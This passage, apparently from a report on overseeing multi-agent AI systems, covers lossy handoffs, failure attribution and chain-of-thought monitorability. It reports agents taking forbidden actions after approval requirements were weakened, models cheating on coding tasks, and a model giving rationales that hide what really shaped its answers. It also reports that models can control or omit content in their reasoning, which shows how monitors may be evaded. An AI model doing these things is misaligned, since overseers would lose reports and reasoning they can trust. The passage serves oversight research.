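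This may explain why GPT-4.1-mini lost so little in the bank tasks, where the policy manual showed which facts were important. A strong model would probably pass on a plainly relevant fact, such as a holding company's stake. But it could still leave out a director's address, which seems irrelevant until another agent finds eleven other companies registered there. Liu recommends keeping the full record, which an overseer would want anyway, and letting whoever writes the next summary read it.

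### When a requirement turns into a remark

A handoff can also include a fact but omit what follows from it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, give the example of a document that nobody may send outside the company until security approves it. A reviewing agent notices that the approval is missing. The handoff includes this but describes the approval as a formality for later, and the next agent tries to send the document.

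One study tested several ways of weakening a handoff while keeping the underlying permissions the same. When the handoff left the missing approval for the next agent to deal with, the approval requirement lost its force in 76.7% of cases, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. After repeated compression, the requirement lost its force more often, in 97.2% of cases, but this led to a forbidden action in only 31.9%. When the handoff stated the requirement in full, the agents never chose a forbidden action.

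A safe outcome can therefore hide a bad handoff. Sun and colleagues examined 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged. The next agent chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Restoring the full requirement cut this to zero. Telling the agent to check its authorization cut it to 1.6% but left the faulty text in the record, where a later agent or an auditor could rely on it.

Sun and colleagues designed these handoffs to put requirements under pressure and told the receiving agents to treat the handoff as authoritative, so their rates don't show how often requirements weaken in ordinary work. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, searched summaries that models wrote during simulated tasks for a different fault, rules that the record doesn't support. Two AI readers confirmed invented restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4% of the summaries from two open models, and invented permissions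 in 0.1% and 1.3%. The readers checked only summaries that an automatic filter had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. Part of the cause was a vague sentence in the models' instructions, "Some actions need approval." Replacing it with one that explained where requirements come from cut invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% on new kinds of task.

Structured handoffs are a common remedy for both omissions and weakened rules. The designer specifies a field for each item the next agent needs, and software checks that the fields are filled. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an employee asks a chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as free text. The booking agent assumes that the traveller leaves from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot passes a form instead, the booking agent sees that the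 departure airport is blank and asks for it.

Sun and colleagues' results offer some support for this. When compression kept the handoff's structure, requirements still weakened in 27.8% of cases, but no forbidden actions followed. Fields work best when the designer knows in advance what will matter. A form for customer checks would probably have a field for owners with large stakes, but perhaps none for an address that later turns out to be suspicious.

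### Why readable messages can form an unreadable system

Even if every handoff at the bank is complete and every message is clear, the officer may still be unable to work out why the bank approved the importer. The plan is in the orchestrator's context, the evidence is spread over several subagents' contexts, and the reason for setting some of that evidence aside may not appear in any report. Reid and colleagues call this oversight illegibility. Each log is readable, but the officer has to combine them to reconstruct one chain of reasoning, and the work grows with the number of agents. The critics of factored cognition made the same point about checking parts one at a time.

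Reid and colleagues describe three ways an investigation can fail. The log may have gaps, or it may be complete but nobody can identify the decisive step. There may also be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. In the last case, they would attribute the harm to all the participating agents together, and they advise companies to decide in advance which people are accountable for the system.

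Agents also work faster than people can review. Reviewers who face constant approval requests start to approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills to judge the work. A map of which agents exchanged information can help, as can tools for searching and grouping the logs. A company can also test its reviewers by asking them to reconstruct finished jobs, or by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many they catch.

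### Finding the agent that caused a failure

The best-known classification of failures in agent teams comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They developed it from a close reading of 150 logs, and their full dataset has more than 1,600 logs from seven frameworks for building agent teams. They identify 14 types of failure in three categories:

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
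|---|---|---|
| System design | about 44% | ignoring the task specification, repeating steps, losing the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | about 32% | acting against stated reasoning, not asking for clarification, withholding information |
| Task verification | about 24% | stopping too early, checking the result badly or not at all |

Better communication between agents would therefore leave most of these failures in place. The shares also depend on which systems the researchers study. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), 63% of the failures collected from GitHub fit none of the 14 types. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that arise only when agents keep private contexts or answer to different people, such as when one agent has a useful capability that the others never discover.

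To repair a system, an overseer needs to know which agent caused a failure and at which step. Chen and colleagues tested how well language models can work this out from 220 failed runs of three agent systems. Human experts had marked the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If one agent made a mistake and a second agent responsible for catching it failed to do so, the experts blamed the missed check, because the system could still have recovered until then.

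A model that could search complete logs named the right agent 65.9% of the time but the right step only 30.3% of the time. When it had only the agents' outputs, the figures fell to about 54% and 17%. Letting it rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy to 33.3%. In these tests, the model also had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, its step accuracy with complete logs was 26.1%.

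Mistakes early in a run can be especially hard to trace. In Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and a fixed team of specialists, the model found 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later.

Newer models have improved on some of these results. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a method using Claude Opus 5 that finds the right step in 55.2% of failures in automatically generated agent teams, but only 29.3% in hand-built ones. One of the simpler methods tested in *DeFA* (2026) identifies the exact step 27.2% of the time and comes within three steps 60.9% of the time, which may be close enough for an officer who can read the surrounding messages.

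Some of the apparent errors may reflect real ambiguity, since experts can reasonably disagree about which step caused a failure (*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). One way to avoid this ambiguity is to create failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. Models already find the cause of almost every single-agent failure in this benchmark, so *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests only the multi-agent runs. An inserted error is probably also easier to find than the losses Li and Wang measured, where every statement in a report may be true but one fact is missing.

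## When separate agents do better or worse than one

Splitting a job among agents can make the result worse, because handoffs lose facts. It can also help, because a single agent has to work from a growing context, and language models often make more mistakes as their contexts fill up. Researchers disagree about which problem matters more. Some have proved that a team of agents passing summaries can't beat a single ideal agent with the same information. Others have used more than a million separate model calls to finish a task that single agents had failed to complete.

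The answer matters for oversight because developers will divide a system anyway if that improves its decisions.

### The case for a single agent

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, rest their case on the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent can see, and $M$ the messages that agents write on the basis of $C$. The mutual information $I(Y;C)$ measures how much knowing $C$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Because the messages come from $C$ alone,

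$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

A summary can keep or discard information about the answer, but it can't add any.

Suppose a deciding agent reads the summary $M$ and is right 80% of the time. An agent that sees $C$ could write the same summary and decide from it in the same way, so it could also be right 80% of the time. Therefore, if $P_e$ is the lowest error rate achievable from the given information, $P_e(C) \le P_e(M)$.

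An early version of *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) contains a related proof. According to *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026), the proof shows that an ideal decision maker with all the information does at least as well as any network of agents, unless the agents bring in new information from outside.

In the later version, Ao and colleagues tested what happens when the coordinating agent can go back to the original records. They gave agents eight scheduling problems and short reports from specialists. A planner working from the reports got five right, and so did a reviewer with the same reports. A reviewer that could open the records got all eight right. The planner and the first reviewer had made the best decisions the reports allowed, so more thinking would not have helped. A bank could apply this by letting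 its deciding agent open the documents behind a summary.

These proofs concern the best possible use of information, which real language models don't achieve. Tran and Kiela assume "perfect context utilization", meaning that the single agent uses a fact on page 200 as well as it would if given only that fact. The inequality also has no term for computation, so a fair test has to give both systems the same amount of computation. *PACE* (2026) notes that a team can get around the limit when a single agent reasons less well over long contexts, or when the task calls for separate contexts or for tools running in parallel.

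For their experiments, Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams equal allowances of reasoning tokens. They used four models from 2025 on questions that require several facts to be chained together. In the sequential design, the closest to a pipeline, a planner divides the question into steps, separate workers take them in order, and a final call combines the results. In the debate design, two agents answer separately and then criticize each other. Average accuracy across the models and two sets of questions was:

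| Reasoning tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens the models hardly reason, so the first row is of little use for comparing the setups. With a larger budget the single agent does best, although debate nearly matches it.

On the harder set of questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent alone was right on 124 questions and the sequential team alone on 72. The team's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led to an answer that never appeared in the single agent's reasoning. But the team also drifted from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, it reached the right answer in its reasoning and then gave a different one.

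Tran and Kiela also damaged the context on purpose. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70% the sequential team was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences hurt both systems, and the single agent still did better. This supports the idea that the single agent's advantage depends on how well it can use its context. It doesn't show how long a bank's file has to be before splitting the work between agents helps, because a long file is not much like a randomly corrupted one.

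### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took the opposite approach and split a task as finely as they could. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. In earlier tests, language models working alone began to fail after five or six discs.

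Their system makes a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, for every move. Each call receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the new position. Several calls attempt the same move, and the system accepts an answer once it is $k$ votes ahead of every other answer. If each call is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong calls agree on the same mistake, the accepted move is right with probability

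$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Suppose each call has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues saw when responses were short. Without voting, the system would make about 1,000 mistakes over the whole puzzle. With $k=3$, the value they used, the expected number of mistakes falls to about 0.001.

That calculation assumes that the calls make their mistakes independently. To reduce shared mistakes, the system throws away any response that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since both are often signs of confused reasoning. The system completed the puzzle without an error, although one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

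Splitting the moves across calls makes the voting practical. If each call had to produce 50 moves, two calls would agree only if they matched on all 50, and the computation needed to reach a decision rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The puzzle is unusually easy to divide, though. The prompt supplies the strategy, and a short, correct description of the discs gives the next agent everything else it needs. Few real jobs can be described so briefly and completely. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle, and say they were testing whether agents could carry out a plan, not whether they could find one.

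### Trading long contexts against lossy handoffs

Anchan and Sen argue that the two sides are describing different conditions, and they put both into one model. Each step of a task fails with probability $\varepsilon(c)$, where $c$ is the number of tokens in the agent's context. They measure the damage in log-loss:

$$g(c) = -\log\bigl(1-\varepsilon(c)\bigr)$$

Here $\log$ is the natural logarithm, so a 1% chance of failure is a log-loss of about 0.01. Log-loss is useful because it adds across steps. If the steps fail independently and the task needs all of them to succeed, the chance of success is $e^{-G}$, where $G$ is the total log-loss. Each handoff adds a further loss $h$ for information lost in the summary.

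Their example is an agent that works through a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, a summary takes 300, and each handoff costs $h = 0.02$. The log-loss of a step is

$$g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005\,c$$

Anchan and Sen chose these numbers to be plausible. They did not measure them.

At step $t$, a single agent has $1{,}000 + 400t$ tokens in its context, which gives a log-loss of $0.007 + 0.002t$. Over $L$ steps this adds up to

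$$G_{\text{one}}(L) = 0.007L + 0.001L(L+1)$$

Now suppose a new agent takes over after every transaction. The first has no summary to read, and its log-loss is 0.009. Each later agent sees $1{,}000 + 300 + 400 = 1{,}700$ tokens, for a log-loss of 0.0105, and the handoff before it costs another 0.02. The total is

$$G_{\text{split}}(L) = 0.009 + 0.0305(L-1)$$

The single agent's loss grows with the square of the ledger's length, while the split system's grows in a straight line. At 21 steps the totals are 0.609 for one agent and 0.619 for the split system. At 22 steps they are 0.660 and 0.6495, so this is where splitting first wins. The same formulas give these chances of getting through the whole ledger, with a further column for a system that hands off after every five transactions:

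| Steps | One agent | New agent every step | New agent every five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% | 40.8% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16.2% |

Handing off after every transaction is too frequent, because each handoff adds log-loss $h$. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent in this model is about $\sqrt{2h/(\lambda k)}$, where $\lambda$ is the extra log-loss per token of context and $k$ is the number of tokens each step adds. For the ledger that is $\sqrt{0.04/0.002}$, or about 4.5. With five steps per agent, splitting already does better than a single agent at 10 steps, so the crossover at 22 steps applies only to handing off after every transaction.

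Both sides of the dispute appear as special cases. If accuracy doesn't fall as the context grows, handoffs only lower accuracy and a single agent does better at any length, as Tran and Kiela conclude. In the million-step puzzle, $h$ must be practically zero, because even a loss of 0.00001 per handoff would leave less than a 0.01% chance of completing a million of them successfully.

In this model the benefit comes from starting with a fresh context, which doesn't strictly require a second agent. A single agent that periodically summarizes its own history and continues from the summary counts as a split system and has the same kind of loss. So a bank that uses one agent on a very long case may still lose information when the agent summarizes, and it should log those summaries too.

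### Testing the prediction

Anchan and Sen then ran a real ledger task in which gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, had to keep a running balance. Some transactions released or reversed an earlier one and identified it only by its number, so the agent needed to know the earlier amount. In the split system, a new agent took over after every five transactions and started from a short note.

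They first measured the two costs separately. Single agents got 2.7% of steps wrong when the context held fewer than 2,000 tokens and 71% when it held more than 36,000. To find the handoff cost, they had the model do the same five transactions twice, once continuing from its full history and once starting from a note. After they corrected for the difference in context length, the cost came to about 0.036 per handoff. These measurements put the crossover at 10 transactions, and the runs at 20, 50 and 100 gave the following success rates:

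| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Split, predicted | Split, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

These figures exclude transactions with a percentage fee, because one mistake in the balance makes every later fee wrong. The split system still got the final balance exactly right more often, by 64% to 49%, 18% to 4%, and 10% to 0%.

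The predictions were good, but all three lengths lie beyond the expected crossover, so the experiment didn't test whether one agent does better on shorter ledgers. The crossover could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 27 transactions, and the plausible range for the handoff penalty includes zero. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of their analysis after the runs. They tested only one small model, set to a low level of reasoning, and a model that handles long contexts better would reach the crossover at a higher number of transactions.

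The notes also had an advantage because Anchan and Sen knew beforehand which facts the next agent would need. They told each outgoing agent to record the balance, the open holds and the amounts of the last twelve transactions, and no transaction referred back further than that. Designers of an investigation often don't know which facts will matter later, and the agents in Li and Wang's bank tasks lost facts that decided the case.

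Even the effect of a long context depends on what counts as a failure. In a pilot, Anchan and Sen put arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The share of wrong numbers rose only from 5.5% to 6%. But the share of responses that omitted a final line, which the instructions at the top required, rose from zero to 25.5%. In 47 of those 51 responses, the number was correct. If the same thing happens to rules such as "get approval before sending", an agent on a long job could stop following its restrictions while still doing the task well. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating the instruction next to the question would help.

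### Which jobs gain, and what they cost

Results from a wider range of tasks are mixed, roughly in line with the model. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found gains on some kinds of task and losses of up to 70% on sequential planning, according to Anchan and Sen's summary. The paper's formula for predicting when extra agents help explained only 37% of the variation in cross-validation, so a developer can't yet tell from a task's description whether adding agents will help.

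Yuan and colleagues offer a more specific test. They draw a job as a graph whose links show which steps depend on which, and look for bridges, single links whose removal would cut the job into separate parts. A bridge is a good place for a handoff because only one thing has to cross it. When many links run between two parts, a summary is likely to miss some of them. They compared one agent with three existing multi-agent methods and with their own method, which starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge. These are the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with the total tokens read and written in brackets:

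| Type of task | One agent | Existing multi-agent methods | Splitting at predicted bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | 76.7 (483M) | 67.5–71.5 (545M–637M) | 75.5 (511M) |
| Writing a code repository | 48.7 (1,418M) | 41.0–47.4 (1,394M–1,577M) | 49.2 (1,293M) |
| Research reports | 51.5 (2,812M) | 48.4–54.4 (3,261M–3,918M) | 55.2 (2,765M) |
| Everyday assistant tasks | 53.6 (191M) | 52.7–65.9 (221M–237M) | 71.8 (188M) |

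Results with GPT-5.6 Luna were similar, except that one agent also did slightly better than bridge-splitting on code repositories. So splitting the job helps little or not at all with command-line work and programming, but a well-placed split improves results on research reports and everyday tasks at about the same total cost.

The existing methods used 13% to 32% more tokens than one agent on command-line work and 16% to 39% more on research reports. Extra computation can improve results without any division of labour, so claims that a team is better need to account for it. According to Tran and Kiela, Anthropic's 2025 account of its own multi-agent research system attributes much of the system's apparent advantage to the additional computation.

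Splitting can also save tokens. An agent rereads its whole context at every step, so its token use grows quickly on a long job. On Anchan and Sen's ledgers of 100 transactions, the single agent read about 2 million tokens per ledger and the split system read about 200,000. But the bridge-splitting agents that produced research reports with DeepSeek wrote 20 million tokens, compared with 7 million for one agent. An overseer may have to read what they write.

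How well separate agents do can depend as much on who designs the split as on the task. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six frameworks that design teams of agents automatically. The baseline was to ask one model the same question five times and take the most common answer. It generally did better on science questions, programming and web research, often for less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was very hard mathematics, where some of the frameworks helped GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

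They then built a task that should suit a team of agents. Each problem has 30 days of share prices for many companies and a list of investors' trades, and the system has to work out which investor reached a profit target first or last. GPT-5 scored 57.0% with the voting baseline, and the best automatic framework scored 6 points higher at 1.9 times the cost. A system designed by experts scored 96.5% and cost only about 16% more than the baseline. In this system, one agent reads the problem and sets out its structure. For each investor, a second agent then finds the relevant prices and a third does the calculations. Ordinary code compares the results.

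The 39.5-point gain shows how much a good split can achieve, but splitting alone probably accounts for only part of it. The experts wrote the task and the system together, and ordinary code, which the baseline didn't have, did some of the work. The workers also need to be capable enough. The same design raised the much weaker GPT-4o only from 22.1% to 22.6%, because the model kept making mistakes in finding prices and calculating. Kim and colleagues' findings seem to conflict with this. According to Tran and Kiela's summary, they found that the benefits occur mainly with weaker models or in harder settings and shrink as models improve. The two findings are compatible if a split helps most when a model can do each part of a task but not the whole.

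The automatic frameworks did poorly partly because they often weren't dividing the work. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that the GPT-5 agents in one framework agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. Giving every agent the same generic role worked slightly better than assigning specialist roles (54.4% against 53.4%). Another framework was meant to search for clever arrangements, but in 7 of 14 cases it settled on running one prompt three times and combining the answers.

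Voting of that kind can reduce errors only so far, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Anchan and Sen give the example of a step that fails 5.5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.12 between the copies' failures. If the correlation comes from occasions when every copy fails together, even unlimited votes leave an error rate of $0.055 \times 0.12$, or about 0.7%. Other patterns of shared failure could leave an error rate as high as 3.1%. A bank that uses five copies of one model to check a decision therefore gets less protection than it would from five independent reviewers.

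Idle roles add expense and can mislead an overseer. The log would show sensible messages from a researcher, a critic and a verifier, even when the first agent's answer would have gone through regardless. In one of the frameworks, the final verifier tended to pick answers that came early in its context, and it chose answers from later rounds less than 15% of the time. Jwalapuram and colleagues propose judging such systems by how much each role changes the final decision. The bank's officer can test this by editing a message and rerunning the next step.

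## Reading an agent's written reasoning

The bank's log shows that the gathering agent left a third director out of its summary, but not why. If the agent reasoned in writing first, its chain of thought may contain the reason, perhaps a note that the director resigned in March. An overseer who saves this text gets a boundary inside a single agent, between one stretch of its thinking and the next. The agent keeps its whole context across that boundary, so no facts are lost in a handoff.

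OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that reading an agent's written reasoning is the company's main way of checking whether the behaviour a model learned in training carries over to new situations. He adds that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less.

### Why long reasoning passes through text

A transformer normally produces each token in a single pass through its layers. Attention lets the pass draw on earlier tokens, but each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. In a 50-layer model, about 50 layers of computation can build on one another before the next token comes out, however long the prompt is. The new token becomes input to the next pass, which can build on it. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can therefore chain about 1,000 passes.

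In an example from Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, a model is asked for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. It tries 5 and 5, gets a product of 25, and moves on to 3 and 7. The failed attempt stays in the text, where a person can read it and later passes can use it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, argues that transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks so that later passes can use it. Korbak also noted that models struggled to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to.

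The design of a transformer doesn't guarantee that the words in an agent's written reasoning mean what they appear to mean. Later passes can attend to the activations of earlier tokens, so extra tokens give the model more room to compute, regardless of which words they spell. Whether the text is informative depends on training.

Ought wanted people to supervise the steps of a model's reasoning, whereas OpenAI tries to reward the result and leave the reasoning alone. Pachocki argues that a model then has no direct incentive in training to hide a bad plan from its chain of thought. If OpenAI punished bad plans that appeared in the text, the model might learn to follow them without writing them down. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues raised this risk in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They also found that a monitor reading the chain of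 thought could be far better at catching a model that cheated on programming tasks than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

Not grading an agent's written reasoning removes one pressure on it, but training on results can still change the text's purpose. Cao and colleagues never graded their model's sub-questions, but the sub-questions still came to contain the answers.

### Five conditions

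Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list what has to hold before reading the reasoning is of any use, and propose something that developers could report for each condition:

| Condition | How it can fail | What developers could report |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning exists, and hard tasks need it | The model reasons in its activations instead | Raw reasoning and details of the architecture, open to qualified outsiders |
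| People can read it | It drifts into compressed shorthand | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects the model's actual computation | The text justifies an answer the model had already settled on | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
| The monitor catches harm | The monitor is weak, colludes, or accepts a plausible excuse | The share of harmful acts that escape it |
| Reading adds something to watching actions | The reasoning is too thin to help, or actions reveal as much | The gap between monitors with and without the reasoning |

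If an early condition fails, it undermines the ones after it. For example, if the model no longer needs to write out its reasoning, the overseer sees only the part of the work that the model happened to write down, even if the scratchpad is legible and honest. Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish and found that no company reports on all five conditions, though each condition is covered by at least one of them.

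### How much a model can do without writing

Researchers measure a model's unwritten reasoning with a time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model gets right half the time when it has to answer at once. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put GPT-6 Astra's horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that some of the problems may have leaked into Astra's training data.

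*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar result on a wider set of tasks, putting the horizon probably between 15 and 40 minutes and possibly anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the set. It improved most on tasks that take many steps in a row, which were supposed to need written reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, five months before Astra's release, the same researchers had forecast that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

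Mathematics problems and puzzles are more compact than a customer's file, so Astra's performance on them doesn't show that it could do half an hour of a compliance officer's work without writing out its reasoning. But matching two dates of birth is far easier than a competition problem. A deciding agent built on Astra could do that without writing out any reasoning, and the officer would see only its verdict and whatever reason it chose to give.

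OpenAI doesn't plan to offer customers a version of Astra with reasoning switched off. Yet Astra often writes little reasoning even when it is allowed to write more, and some of its chains of thought are empty.

### Looped transformers

Shortly before Astra's release, *The Information*, a technology news outlet, reported that the model used a design called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. The design sends a token's activations through the same layers more than once before the model writes anything. If $L_{\text{fixed}}$ layers run once and $L_{\text{loop}}$ layers run $T$ times, the effective depth is

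$$L_{\text{eff}} = L_{\text{fixed}} + T \cdot L_{\text{loop}}$$

Raschka gives two examples. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, runs its 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. One version of ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. Looping saves memory because the model stores each layer's weights only once, but it takes about as much computation as running 44 or 192 separate layers would.

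The worry is that a deeper pass can hold a longer chain of steps, so the model needs to write down fewer of them. In principle, a developer could increase $T$ until very little reasoning had to appear in text.

OpenAI has not clearly confirmed that Astra is looped. Raschka thinks it very likely is, and quotes Pachocki's reply to the reports, which puts the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Either two loops or a taller stack of ordinary layers would fit that statement. We also can't tell from it whether Astra is deeper than GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison that matters for the sudden fall in monitorability. Pachocki attributes the decline to causes other than architecture.

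Raschka doubts that looping is the cause, because larger, more capable models also do more of their work outside the text. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses about 80% more tokens to reach similar performance, yet few people have worried that this makes Sol harder to oversee. A stronger model plausibly writes less because it makes fewer false starts. But false starts and second thoughts are often what a monitor most needs to see, and they disappear whether the extra depth comes from loops or from size.

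Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, directly tested the effect of looping. They used two small Ouro models (1.4 and 2.6 billion weights) because researchers can change the number of loops without changing anything else. In five of the eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess, and in the other three it included a condition that the model should take into account. A monitor then judged whether the chain of thought contained an acknowledgment that the model had relied on the added information.

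The models would have got some questions right without help, so Wang and colleagues first estimate how many correct answers were due to the addition. Let $p_1$ be the share of correct answers with it and $p_0$ the share without it. At least a fraction $R = (p_1 - p_0)/p_1$ of the correct answers depended on it. If the monitor flags a fraction $f$ of the correct answers, then

$$\text{monitorability} = \min\!\left(\frac{f}{R},\, 1\right)$$

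Suppose a guess raises accuracy from 40% to 80%. Then $R$ is 0.5, and a monitor that flags 30% of the correct answers gets a score of 0.6.

When the prompt told the smaller model not to mention the guess, going from four loops to eight lowered the score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The other five tasks showed no clear decline. Neither changes in accuracy nor the length of the reasoning explained the pattern. In some of the deeper runs, the model treated the user's guess as a check on work it had supposedly done itself.

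Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no general disadvantage, though the comparison is noisy because the models were trained differently. The Ouro models normally run with four loops, so eight is unusual for them, and both models are tiny by current standards. The study supports only the narrow conclusion that extra depth can make it easier for a model to leave something out when prompted to, and it can't explain what happened with Astra.

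### Reasoning with no text at all

Some experimental models replace the written steps with internal states. The model feeds the numbers from its last layer back in as input, without choosing a word. According to Davies and Bearman, no developer has confirmed using this method in a frontier model.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, asked how much oversight would remain if models reasoned in internal states instead of text. They trained versions of a model with a billion weights to answer directly, to reason in text, or to reason in internal states. On school mathematics, the version that answered directly got 25.5% right and the version that reasoned in text got 61.9%. Two versions that used internal states got about 56%, so they kept most of the benefit of reasoning but produced no written reasoning to read.

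The monitor had to detect when a hint in the question had changed the model's answer. Reasoning in text helped in mathematics, because a model that used the hint often wrote equations that led to a different number from its answer. It helped less on everyday questions, where many lines of reasoning can support the same answer. The most dependable monitor across all versions was a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was in text.

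The result is encouraging for a developer who can see inside the model, but outsiders usually can't. The probe also learned from labelled examples of the exact behaviour it had to detect, and an overseer looking for unknown kinds of misconduct has no such examples. Someone reading a chain of thought can notice something that nobody thought to look for.

### Can people read it, and is it true?

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, used a language model to score chains of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). Several frontier models scored highly on hard problems. Emmons and colleagues intended the scores to measure ordinary behaviour, and warned that they don't replace tests on models that are trying to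 evade a monitor.

The UK institute found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than its predecessors. Its testers could generally follow the reasoning, but they encountered more unclear phrases. They also saw early signs that the reasoning becomes harder to read later in long jobs. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which the company calls monitoring "more challenging compared to past models" but describes the reasoning itself as legible and informative.

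Readable reasoning can still be false. A model may work out its answer first and then compose reasons for it. It may need the extra tokens for computation that the words don't describe, or it may hide a message in innocent-looking text, which is called steganography. Davies and Bearman recommend a different test for each problem. A tester can plant hints to detect reasons composed afterwards, and can insert mistakes to see whether the answer depends on the words, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did. To look for steganography, the tester rewords the text while keeping its meaning. If accuracy falls, the model was using something other than the meaning.

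OpenAI found a case of the first kind in its tests. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of the opinion. Longer reasoning did not fix this.

Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models problems along with an unrelated rule for their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rule in 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one trial, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, and then answered correctly.

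A model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily use that ability to deceive. But half of Korbak's case for trusting the text was that models had difficulty hiding things, and that half is much weaker for Astra. By contrast, Google DeepMind assessed that Argon has no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro after accounting for length, and Anthropic found a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1 with one kind of prompt.

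### What the monitors caught

To compare monitors, OpenAI uses tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The question might be whether a hint changed its answer, which steps it took, or whether its output has some property, such as cheating. The score combines the true positive rate (TPR), the share of real cases that the monitor catches, with the true negative rate (TNR), the share of innocent cases that it clears:

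$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \mathrm{TPR} \times \mathrm{TNR}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of misconduct and clears 90% of innocent cases scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

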